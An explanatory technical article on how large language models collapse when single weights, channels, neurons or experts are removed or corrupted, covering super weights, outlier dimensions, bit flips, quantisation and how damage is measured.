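# How large language models fail when a few of their parameters are removed

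## The parts of a language model and the ways to damage them

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Such a model can tolerate a good deal of random damage. When Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped randomly chosen bits in the stored weights of OPT-125M, a small model, its predictions stayed close to normal in most of 500 trials. But when Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, a much larger model with roughly seven billion weights, it produced gibberish. Explaining both results requires knowing where in the model a damaged weight sits and what each experiment did to it.

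### The path of one token

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models process them with a design called the transformer. This section describes the version used in Meta's Llama models, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains this version in detail.

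An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width (3,072 in Google's Gemma-7B). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and every block works by addition:

new vector = old vector + block(normalised old vector)

This running sum is called the residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so what one block adds stays until a later block adds something that cancels it.

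The normalisation step divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the model's width, so that every block receives an input of the same overall size. As a side effect, one huge entry shrinks the others to almost nothing. For example, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) is unchanged, but (1000, 1, 1, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002).

The attention block moves information between tokens. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The block compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and uses the matches to compute a weighted average of their values. A fourth matrix writes the result back to the residual stream. The block runs many copies of this process, called heads, in parallel.

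The feed-forward block treats each token separately. Two matrices, the gate projection and the up projection, each expand the vector, typically to three or four times its length. The block passes the gate's result through a smooth function called SiLU, multiplies the two long lists entry by entry (written ⊙), and uses a last matrix, the down projection, to compress the product back to the model's width:

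output = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate · h) ⊙ (W_up · h) )

The down projection comes up often in the literature on fragile parameters because it contained every weight that Yu and colleagues found to ruin a model when removed.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, the program takes the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

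### Weights, neurons, channels, layers and experts

A weight is a single entry in a matrix, identified by its row and column. The weight whose removal ruins Llama-7B is in the down projection of layer 2, at row 3968 and column 7003, counting from zero.

A neuron computes one number from its inputs, using a whole row of weights. The table below shows a toy down projection with four inputs and three output neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by the matching weight in its row and adds the results.

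| | Input 1 (value 1) | Input 2 (value 2) | Input 3 (value 1) | Input 4 (value 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output neuron 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Output neuron 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Setting the single weight 5 to zero changes the outputs from (4, 11, 5) to (4, 1, 5). Removing output neuron 2 has the same effect as zeroing all four weights in its row, and gives (4, 0, 5). Silencing input 2, a neuron of the expanded middle stage, has the same effect as zeroing a column, and gives (4, 1, 3). Gemma-7B's down projection has 3,072 rows and 24,576 columns. Removing one of its output neurons therefore disables 24,576 weights at once, so the result doesn't show what removing a single weight would do.

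Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report that a 72-billion-parameter model has over 1.1 billion neurons. If every neuron had its own row of weights, there could be at most some tens of millions, because rows in a model of that size have thousands of entries. The total must therefore come from some other way of counting, and any fraction of neurons removed that is calculated from it depends on that method too.

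A channel is one position in a vector, followed across all the tokens of a text. Output neuron 2 of the down projection computes a value and always writes it to channel 2 of the residual stream, so the terms "neuron" and "channel" often appear together. A layer is much larger and consists of one attention block and one feed-forward block.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks instead of one. Each of these networks is called an expert and has its own gate, up and down projections. A small matrix called the router scores the experts for every token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by score. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*). The whole model has about 30 billion weights, so each expert has at most about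 five million.

### Removing a part and corrupting it

Researchers remove parts to find out what depends on them, a procedure known as ablation. They set a weight to zero, mask a neuron by forcing its output to zero, or leave an expert out of the sum. Other experiments keep the part and change its value. Yu and colleagues, for example, multiplied their special weights by factors between 0 and 3. Hardware faults and attacks flip bits in the memory that holds the weights.

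Liu and Chen give a formula for damage to a single weight: the immediate change in a neuron's output equals the incoming activation times the change in the weight. Activations can differ greatly between channels. In one layer of OPT-125M, a single channel reaches about 6 while those around it mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same change to a weight has about thirty times the effect there. The formula describes only one matrix and does not bound the error in the model's final answer.

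Setting a weight to zero only removes its contribution. Corrupting a weight can have a larger effect, because a flipped bit can make the weight extremely large. The number format determines how large it can become.

Many models store weights in 16-bit floating point. A number in the bfloat16 format (BF16) has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, and stands for

± 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

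Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, work out how flipping each kind of bit changes a number. Flipping the sign bit turns x into −x. Flipping a fraction bit changes the value by at most half. Flipping exponent bit p, counting from zero, multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2^p if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the top exponent bit, that factor is about 3 × 10³⁸. Weights are rarely larger than 2 in magnitude, and any number below that has a 0 in the top exponent bit, so flipping this bit almost always enlarges the weight. For instance, 0.5 has the exponent 126, or 01111110 in binary, and flipping the first digit changes the exponent to 254.

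The older half-precision format (FP16) has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and its largest finite value is 65,504. INT8, a common form of quantisation, stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, and a scale shared by a group of weights converts it back to a real value. Flipping one bit changes an INT8 weight by at most 128 times that scale.

| Format | How it stores 0.5 | After a flip of the most damaging bit |
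|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2⁻¹ | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 2⁻¹ | 32,768 |
| INT8 with a scale of 0.01 | 50 × 0.01 | −0.78 |

Measurements agree with the arithmetic. Ko and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-1B, errors in sign and fraction bits did little harm until the error rate reached about one in 100,000, whereas errors in the top exponent bit could break the model at a rate of one in a trillion. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports that electromagnetic pulses aimed at embedded networks widened the range of FP16 weights about a millionfold, while integer weights stayed within the bound set by their scale. However, the scale is also a stored number, and Liu and Chen point out that corrupting it changes a whole group of weights together.

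In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) rank number formats by how well a model recovers from a bit flip, with quantised integers best, followed by FP16, 32-bit floating point and BF16. They flipped bits in activations, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about stored weights. A corrupted weight affects every pass through the model until it is reloaded, while a corrupted activation directly affects only one. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, three models averaged 42.43% without faults. A fault while the model was reading the prompt lowered the average to 40.18% when it hit an activation and 38.23% when it hit a weight.

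### Measuring the damage

The usual yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a text surprises the model. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t, given the tokens before it) )

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, their average is 1.386, and the perplexity is exp(1.386) = 4. A model that chose among four equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. If damage divides only the last probability by a thousand, the perplexity rises to 40.

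Qin and colleagues treat a model as having collapsed when its perplexity rises tenfold. Liu and Chen set the threshold at a perplexity of 100, whatever the starting value. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 150,000. A perplexity far above the vocabulary size therefore indicates that the damaged model has become confident in wrong tokens and predicts worse than it would by guessing evenly.

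A model can also collapse with only a small rise in perplexity. When Su and colleagues removed ten experts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, its perplexity rose from 3.33 to 5.18, but its average score on five tests of science, mathematics and programming fell from 75.64 to 1.81. Removing three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity much more, from 8.70 to 59.86, yet its average score on nine easier tests fell only from 70.22 to 55.00. The scores are not directly comparable because the tests differ, but judged by perplexity alone, Qwen3-30B-A3B would wrongly seem the more damaged model. A likely reason is that the model is given the true text before every token when perplexity is calculated, whereas a model writing a long solution has to build on its own earlier words, including any mistakes.

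Multiple-choice accuracy has a different weakness, which is that it is an easier test than writing free text. The tester usually computes the probability of each offered answer, without having the model write anything, and counts the item as correct if the right answer is more probable than the other three. In greedy free text, each token of the right answer has to be the most probable in the whole vocabulary, which has about 152,000 tokens in the Qwen3 models. Even when a test has the model write a letter, only the first token counts, which is why Huang and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy from faults that occurred later.

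Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, measured this gap in Qwen3-8B after removing half its weights with a pruning method called WANDA. They looked only at questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats. The pruned model could still select the answer but no longer write it for 12% of the English questions, 39% of the Swahili ones and 50% of the Bengali ones. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", although the first token of the correct answer still ranked third. Across all such cases the median rank was 3.5. Greedy decoding picks only the top-ranked token, so a drop of a few places stops the model from writing the correct answer, but that answer can often still beat three given alternatives.

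Wen and colleagues found that a list of options raised accuracy from 46.9% to 75.8% when it included the right answer, but lowered it to 42.2% when it did not. This suggests that the list does more than show what an answer should look like. In the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning hurt multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as free-text accuracy. Still, the gap in favor of multiple choice is not limited to one pruning method. *ShortOPD* (2026) reports multiple-choice averages of 51.14 and 69.41 for two other pruned models, which averaged only 17.23 and 16.17 when they had to generate text.

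Pruning on this scale spreads the damage over the whole model. Yu and colleagues instead removed a single weight from Llama-7B, and report that its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, fell from 73.51% to 0.52%. The damaged model still scored 59.90% on PIQA and 56.12% on WinoGrande. Chance explains some of this apparent survival, since blind guessing scores 50% on these two-option tests.

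## Experiments that remove single weights

Before Llama-7B, researchers had disabled Google's BERT and its relatives, such as RoBERTa, by removing a tiny number of parameters. These models fill in gaps in a passage using the words on both sides of each gap, rather than writing text from left to right. Models of this kind had a reputation for being robust because researchers had pruned 30 to 40% of their weights with little loss.

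### Outlier dimensions in BERT and its relatives

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that this robustness did not extend to a few channels. Each layer of BERT ends with a normalisation step called LayerNorm, which standardises a token's vector and then adjusts every channel with two learned numbers:

output = scaling factor × normalised input + bias

Kovaleva and colleagues defined an outlier dimension as a channel whose scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. For RoBERTa, they lowered the threshold to two standard deviations. To remove an outlier dimension, they set its scaling factor and bias to zero in all twelve layers, a total of 24 parameters.

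In RoBERTa, removing the worst outlier dimension raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from 1.99 to 5.23. Removing both outlier dimensions, a total of 48 parameters, raised it to 7.85, which means perplexity rose from about 7 to about 2,600. When Kovaleva and colleagues instead removed two ordinary dimensions at random, the loss averaged 2.00 over 1,000 trials. In a sentence about the film *Ghostbusters*, the intact model filled the gap before "on June 8" with "released", while the damaged model filled it with "never".

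Setting these 48 parameters to zero deletes two of the 768 channels entirely. A channel whose scaling factor and bias are both zero is zero for every token in every layer, so the intervention is larger than the parameter count makes it look.

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether size alone explained the damage, by removing the largest normalisation parameters of BERT-base regardless of their dimension. The intact model had a loss of 2.30. Removing 48 parameters from the two outlier dimensions raised the loss to 4.53, while removing the same number of parameters, chosen as the largest biases and their partner scaling factors, raised it only to 3.42. When 24 parameters were removed, the losses were close (3.32 for the more damaging dimension and 3.21 for the largest biases). The evidence that position matters as well as size therefore comes mainly from removing 48 parameters.

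Removing the outlier dimensions did much less damage before task training than after it. When Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT-base for a specific task and then removed both outlier dimensions, its scores on nine test sets fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points. When they removed the dimensions before training, the losses were 0.7 to 2.9 points. A model can evidently learn to do without these dimensions if it is trained after they are removed.

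Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the experiment on five separately trained copies of BERT-base. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random channels left it at 84.5%. They found a milder effect in an image classifier and none in models of protein sequences and audio.

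GPT-2, the model in the 2021 study that most resembles current language models, was also the least affected. Removing one channel raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, even though this meant zeroing about 185,000 weights. Kovaleva and colleagues had to zero that many because GPT-2 has no normalisation at the end of a layer, so they removed whole rows of a matrix instead. It took the removal of six channels to multiply the perplexity by more than 300.

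### Finding one weight with a single prompt

Yu and colleagues traced a comparable failure to one weight in Llama-7B, a model about nine times the size of that GPT-2. They searched for the weight using massive activations, which are extremely large values that appear in a few channels for a few tokens. They noticed that the massive activation first appears directly after the down projection of layer 2, and they looked for the weight that produced it.

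If one input of a down projection and the weight that multiplies it are both far larger than the rest, their product makes up nearly all of the resulting output. The channel of that enormous output gives the weight's row in the matrix, and the channel of the enormous input gives its column. In the earlier toy example, the inputs were (1, 2, 1, 1) and the outputs were (4, 11, 5). The second input and the second output are the largest, so the weight to look for is in the second row and second column. That weight is 5, and it supplies 10 of the 11 units of the second output.

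Yu and colleagues run one prompt through the model, record the largest input and output of the down projection in every layer, and look for a layer where both spike. They set the weight they find to zero and repeat until the spikes have mostly gone. The search needs no test data, but it can only detect weights that create massive activations, so it would miss a weight that mattered for some other reason.

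Because one prompt is weak evidence for a claim about a whole model, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B, a small open model, and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. The same nine positions did so for every passage, which supports the view that the spikes do not depend on the prompt. However, Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so some positions spike for every passage even though no one has shown that the model needs them.

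Yu and colleagues published the positions of super weights in nine models with between one billion and about thirty billion weights. Four of the models have exactly one super weight, and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, has the most, with six. Most of the super weights are in early layers, as Yu and colleagues describe them, but one of the four in OLMo-7B is in layer 24 of 32. In every model with several super weights except Phi-3-mini, they are all in the same row of their matrices, so they all write to the same channel of the residual stream.

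### Removing the super weight from Llama-7B

The main experiment compares intact Llama-7B with three altered versions. Accuracy is the average over seven tests, and perplexity is measured on text from Wikipedia (WikiText-2) and the wider web (C4).

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy (%) | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11 | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14 | 1,211.11 | 763.65 |
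| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.22 | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.09 | 720.57 | 476.23 |

Zeroing one weight out of seven billion multiplied the model's perplexity by 214 on WikiText-2 and by 108 on C4. Both increases are far beyond the tenfold rise that Qin and colleagues count as collapse, but short of the "3 orders of magnitude" in Yu and colleagues' abstract. Yu and colleagues also write that accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which would average about 29% on the seven tests. This is roughly right, although the damaged model still did somewhat better than chance on the easier science questions.

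The 7,000 other weights removed for comparison were the largest in the model apart from the super weight, and some were larger than the super weight. They made a stronger control than a random selection would have, because pruning methods often keep large weights on the assumption that they matter most. Yet removing all 7,000 lowered average accuracy by less than one point.

### How much of the damage runs through the massive activation

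Removing the super weight shrinks the massive activation by 75%. To test whether this shrinkage accounts for the collapse, Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight and then restored the massive activation by hand at the layer where it normally first appears. If the weight mattered only because of its effect on this activation, the model should have recovered completely.

Average accuracy partly recovered, rising from 35.14% to about 50%, which Yu and colleagues describe as recovering 42% of the lost quality. They conclude that the massive activation explains only part of the weight's importance. The rest could come from the weight's effect on other tokens, since it writes to the same channel for every token in the text.

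The 42% figure may be too high. On two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the restored model's reported scores match the intact model's to two decimal places. The restored model was otherwise still badly damaged, so a copying error seems more likely than two exact matches. On the other five tests, the restoration recovers 31% of the loss. Perplexity improved even less, as the fall from 1,211 to 721 undoes only about a tenth of the damage on a logarithmic scale. The massive activation is still a partial explanation, but it may explain considerably less of the damage than 42%.

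### What the damaged model predicts

Yu and colleagues averaged Llama-7B's predictions over 500 prompts from LAMBADA, with and without the super weight. Removing it shifted probability towards stopwords, the common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, while a full stop became about five times as likely and a comma about ten times. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

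Puccetti and colleagues had seen something similar in BERT. Without its outlier dimensions, the model filled gaps more often with words that were frequent in its training data and less often with rare ones. Their intervention was much larger, removing two channels in every layer rather than a single weight, and BERT belongs to a different model family. Plausibly, a model that has lost much of its information about the context falls back on words that are common everywhere, but neither experiment tests this directly.

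Making the super weight larger has a much weaker effect than removing it. When Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors of up to 3, the best factor improved average accuracy by 0.04 to 0.4 points in four models. They chose each factor by its score on the same tests, which would tend to produce a small gain even if the scaling had no real effect.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, does not seem to move these weights. Yu and colleagues searched the tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and found the super weights at the same positions as before tuning. Matching positions are weaker evidence than a removal test on the tuned models would be, though *House of Cards* (2024) reports that instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B also contains a few highly influential rows of weights in a single layer.

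### Replication in ten models

In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested whether the collapse occurs in other models. In five models, they zeroed the weights at positions taken from Yu and colleagues. In five others, for which they had no published positions, they zeroed the two weights with the largest magnitudes. None of the ten is a mixture-of-experts model. ARC-Easy is a test of school science questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%.

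| Model | Choice of weights | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | published positions | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | published positions | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | published positions | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | published positions | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | published positions | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |
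| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | largest weights | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3 → 82.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | largest weights | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5 → 74.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | largest weights | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3 → 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | largest weights | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8 → 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | largest weights | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9 → 85.8 |

The first five rows are strong confirmation, because a separate team found the collapse in models from four developers, and perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in every case. An infinite perplexity presumably means that the damaged model gave some of the actual text a probability so low that the computer could not represent the result. Perplexities can be compared only within one study, because the two teams calculated them differently. For the intact Mistral-7B, Yu and colleagues report 5.25 and Subramanian and colleagues report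 8.08 on the same text.

Not all of these rows test a single weight. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed all six positions in Phi-3-mini together, so it is unclear whether zeroing any one of them would be enough to cause the damage. In OLMo-7B they zeroed only two of the four published positions. That model's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet it still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, another case in which multiple-choice accuracy does not reflect most of the damage.

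The last five rows show that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether removing it will cause collapse. Removing the largest weight in Qwen2.5-1.5B did nothing, though its magnitude is 1.20, compared with 0.83 for the largest in OLMo-1B. Yu and colleagues had already found that removing 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B did little harm. Subramanian and colleagues take the five rows as evidence that the collapse does not occur in all language models, but they searched these models for large weights instead of activation spikes. The five models may still contain a super weight elsewhere, and finding out would require a spike search followed by removal.

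The compression study *Float8@2bits* (Putzky, Genzel and colleagues, 2026) applied the spike search to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the five models that had seemed unaffected, and set a threshold for protecting the layers the search flagged. This suggests that the model does have spikes of the relevant kind, but the study did not remove any weights to test how much the model depends on them.

Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, found that a weight's size is informative when compared with the other weights in its column. A weight can stand out in its column and still be smaller than thousands of weights elsewhere. The researchers looked for columns in which the largest weight is at least 1,000 times the median. This rule recovered the published super weights of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B without running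 the models. It misses models in which the channels with massive activations contain no outstanding weight, so the researchers added a second rule based on estimated activations. Such models may have no single critical weight to remove, even if they depend on massive activations just as much.

### Training only the critical weights

Subramanian and colleagues trained only the handful of weights that matter so much, to see whether this would adapt the model efficiently to a new task. They used OLMo-1B, which answers 60.65% of ARC-Easy questions correctly before any further training. They froze the rest of the model and trained the selected weights on ARC-Easy's training set.

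| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Number of trained parameters | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65 |
| Super weight positions | 100 | 25.30 |
| Super weight positions | 4,096 | 26.30 |
| Super weight positions and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.59 |
| Random positions in down projections | 4,096 | 64.18 |
| Whole down projections, by low-rank update | 1.31 million | 68.77 |

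Training the supposedly most important weights reduced the model to guessing, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved it. LoRA, the low-rank update in the last row, worked best. It adjusts every entry of a matrix through the product of two much smaller matrices. The failure therefore does not come from training few weights or from training in the down projections.

The random-position result comes from a single seed, meaning one random draw of positions and one training run. The difference of nearly 38 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 3.5-point improvement over the untrained model could be.

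A more serious problem is that the paper gives two accounts of which positions it trained. The methods section describes them as the largest weights in the model, but the limitations section describes them as the positions that Yu and colleagues found from activation spikes. The second account cannot cover thousands of positions, because Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B. Most of the trained weights are probably very large ones. If so, the random control is not an exact match either, since only 52 of the 100 largest weights are in down projections. The experiment shows that training certain large weights in isolation is destructive, but it is weaker evidence about super weights in the strict sense, the ones whose removal alone makes a model collapse.

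Subramanian and colleagues offer an explanation based on the activations that these weights multiply. If the input to a weight is M times as large as a typical input, changing the weight by a given amount changes the output M times as much. The curvature of the loss, which determines how quickly a step that is too long does harm, is M² times as large. They trained with AdamW, which tends to move all weights by steps of similar size, so a step that is safe for an ordinary weight can be much too long for one with an enormous input.

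Their measurements only partly support this explanation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, M was between 5 and 10 in most layers, so under this explanation the curvature should be 25 to 100 times higher than at an ordinary weight. The measured ratio averaged 2.48, and its median was 0.86, so in more than half of the comparisons the curvature was lower than at a randomly chosen weight. A few positions reached ratios of up to 74.5, and the explanation may hold for them, but it does not describe large weights in general.

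### Protecting super weights in compressed models

Yu and colleagues were interested in super weights mainly because of quantisation, which makes models smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the weights into blocks and spaces a fixed number of values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each block. It then rounds every weight to the closest of these values. One very large weight widens the spacing for the whole block. For example, 4-bit storage allows 16 values. If the ordinary weights in a block lie between −0.05 and 0.05, neighbouring values are about 0.007 apart. Adding a single weight of 2 increases the spacing to about 0.14, so every ordinary weight rounds to one of only two values.

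Clipping the large weight solves this problem but damages the weight itself, which is disastrous if the model depends on it. Yu and colleagues therefore clip the outliers, quantise the block, and then restore the super weight to its original 16-bit value. This made accuracy decline more slowly as the blocks grew, and larger blocks save memory because each block stores its own scale. They also found that two established methods protect super weights without singling them out. AWQ enlarged the super weight of Llama-7B twelvefold before rounding, and SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05% of weights, which included the super weights, in 16 bits.

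The same idea works for activations. Rounding both the weights and the activations of Llama-7B to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 5.83. Restoring just the massive activation lowered it to 5.74, close to the 5.71 of SmoothQuant, a more elaborate method that rescales every channel. The benefit was negligible in Mistral-7B, where perplexity fell from 5.32 to 5.31.

Putzky and colleagues compressed Llama-2-7B to about 4 bits per weight, using 8-bit integers as the underlying format, and its perplexity rose from 5.47 to 22.10. When they spared the down projections that contain super weights from the stronger compression, perplexity was only 5.56. The effect was smaller in Llama-2-70B, where perplexity was 3.83 without this protection and 3.39 with it, compared with 3.32 for the intact model. Since they spared entire matrices, the improvement cannot be credited to the super weights alone.

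The need for protection also depends heavily on the number format. With 8-bit floating point instead of integers, the unprotected Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of only 5.62, probably because floating-point values lie closer together near zero, so one large weight reduces the precision of the small ones less. The harm also did not grow steadily with compression. At about 3 bits per weight, the unprotected integer version had a perplexity of 5.99, far better than at 4 bits. The harm apparently depends largely on how a particular setting happens to round a few critical numbers.

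In more typical 4-bit rounding, super weights account for a modest share of the damage. Ren and colleagues measured how much of the added loss in Llama-2-7B came from the single column that holds its super weight. With ordinary rounding in groups of 128 weights, the column accounted for 0.008 of the 0.055 total increase, or about a seventh. With SeedLM, a method that regenerates weights from stored random seeds, it accounted for 0.020 of 0.067. SeedLM preserved the super weight almost exactly, but the harm arose because it added part of that weight's value to the seven tiny weights stored in the same block, and the massive activation then magnified those errors.

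## Experiments that remove neurons and whole experts

The search for super weights can only find weights that create massive activations. Qin and colleagues instead looked for fragile points by measuring how strongly each neuron reacts to noise, and they removed whole neurons rather than single weights. They tested 21 models from five families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. In every model, they found a set of 3 to 45 neurons whose removal raised perplexity at least tenfold.

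### Ranking neurons by their reaction to noise

The method has two stages. First, Qin and colleagues run a short Wikipedia passage through the model and record the activation of every neuron. They then add random noise to the token vectors at the input and run the passage again, 100 times in all. A neuron's score is the average distance between its normal activation and its noisy one:

score = average of | normal activation − noisy activation |

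In the second stage, they mask the highest-scoring neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity on the passage has risen tenfold.

Because the score is in absolute units, it favours neurons with large activations. A neuron whose activation normally reaches 300 can easily change by 50, while one that stays between −0.2 and 0.2 usually can't. The method was designed to measure sensitivity, but it probably finds many of the same places as a search for massive activations.

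The method returns the smallest set of top-ranked neurons whose removal causes collapse. This set may be larger than necessary, because if the third neuron in the ranking is harmless and the fourth is vital, the method includes both.

The results don't seem to depend on the passage. In a 70-billion-parameter model, 16 texts in five languages all led to the same three neurons. Texts of fewer than ten tokens were less reliable, giving sets of 10 to 39 neurons in a model that otherwise needed seven. Perplexity was almost the same at three levels of numerical precision, so rounding errors do not explain the collapse.

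### Results in 21 models

The table shows six of the models, with perplexity measured on text from Wikipedia (WikiText-103).

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.18 | 1.76 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
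| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |

Larger models are not consistently harder to break. Removing three neurons breaks both the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 models, while breaking the 32-billion-parameter version requires removing 45.

The results described as collapse also vary widely in severity. Gemma-7B's perplexity means that the damaged model gives each actual token a probability of about one in 10²² on average, so it is extremely confident in wrong answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, perplexity rose only about fourteenfold. Qin and colleagues continued down the ranking to 1,000 neurons in that model and never reached a hundredfold increase.

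Most of the critical neurons are output neurons of down projections, in the first and last few layers. Masking the top 1,000 neurons in the gate and up projections raised perplexity from 17.9 to 307 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13.5 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B. Both results are beyond Qin and colleagues' own threshold for collapse, although they say masking these neurons causes only mild damage. The paper also prints the same figures as the result of masking gate neurons at random, so at least one of the labels must be wrong. Masking just four neurons in the down projections still did far more damage, with perplexities about 5,000 times as high in the first model and nearly 800 times as high in the second.

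Further training does not remove the weakness. Removing the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also ruined two earlier base models from the same family, raising the perplexity of Llama-3-70B from 4.35 to about 33 million.

### Four neurons that fail together

In two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues masked every possible combination of the four critical neurons. The table gives the range of perplexities for each number of masked neurons.

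| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| Any one | 18.12 to 18.48 | 13.44 to 13.67 |
| Any two | 18.98 to 19.68 | 13.86 to 14.19 |
| Any three | 22.69 to 24.85 | 15.39 to 30.22 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Removing any one of the four neurons does little harm as long as the others work. Removing three does some harm, and in the worst case more than doubles perplexity in the larger model, but removing all four makes the model useless. Removing the neurons only one at a time would have made all four look unimportant.

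A larger model shows the same jump on a single question. Asked for the capital of France, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gives "Paris" a probability of 74% with one critical neuron masked and 46% with two. With all three masked, the probability falls to 0.0005%, and 30,697 other tokens rank higher.

Qin and colleagues suggest that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit. A simpler explanation is that they are redundant, so some can compensate for the loss of others. Su and colleagues, who searched Llama-3.2-1B for activation spikes, found four critical weights in the down projection of layer 1, all in column 1417 but in different rows. One enormous input therefore feeds four output neurons, which write massive activations to four channels of the residual stream.

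Normalisation could make these four channels nearly interchangeable. In a vector with 2,048 entries, four of which are 300 and the rest 1, normalisation shrinks each ordinary entry to about 0.08. Deleting one, two or three of the large entries raises that value only to 0.09, 0.11 or 0.15, but deleting all four raises it to 1. The measured perplexities show a similar pattern, hardly changing until the last neuron is removed.

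Another experiment by Qin and colleagues fits this account. They multiplied the activations of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by various factors. Setting the activations to zero raised perplexity from 5.54 to 3.85 million, whereas reversing their sign raised it only to 25.81. Normalisation depends on the size of an entry and ignores its sign, so a reversed spike shrinks the other channels just as much. Halving the activations raised perplexity only to 6.09, but reducing them to 30% of their original size raised it to 2,194, which the account does not fully explain.

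The sign reversal also helps answer a common objection to removal experiments. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that setting a neuron to zero can put a model in a state it never normally enters, and that this unusual state may cause part of the damage. Reversing a spike's sign is at least as unusual as removing the spike, yet it did far less harm.

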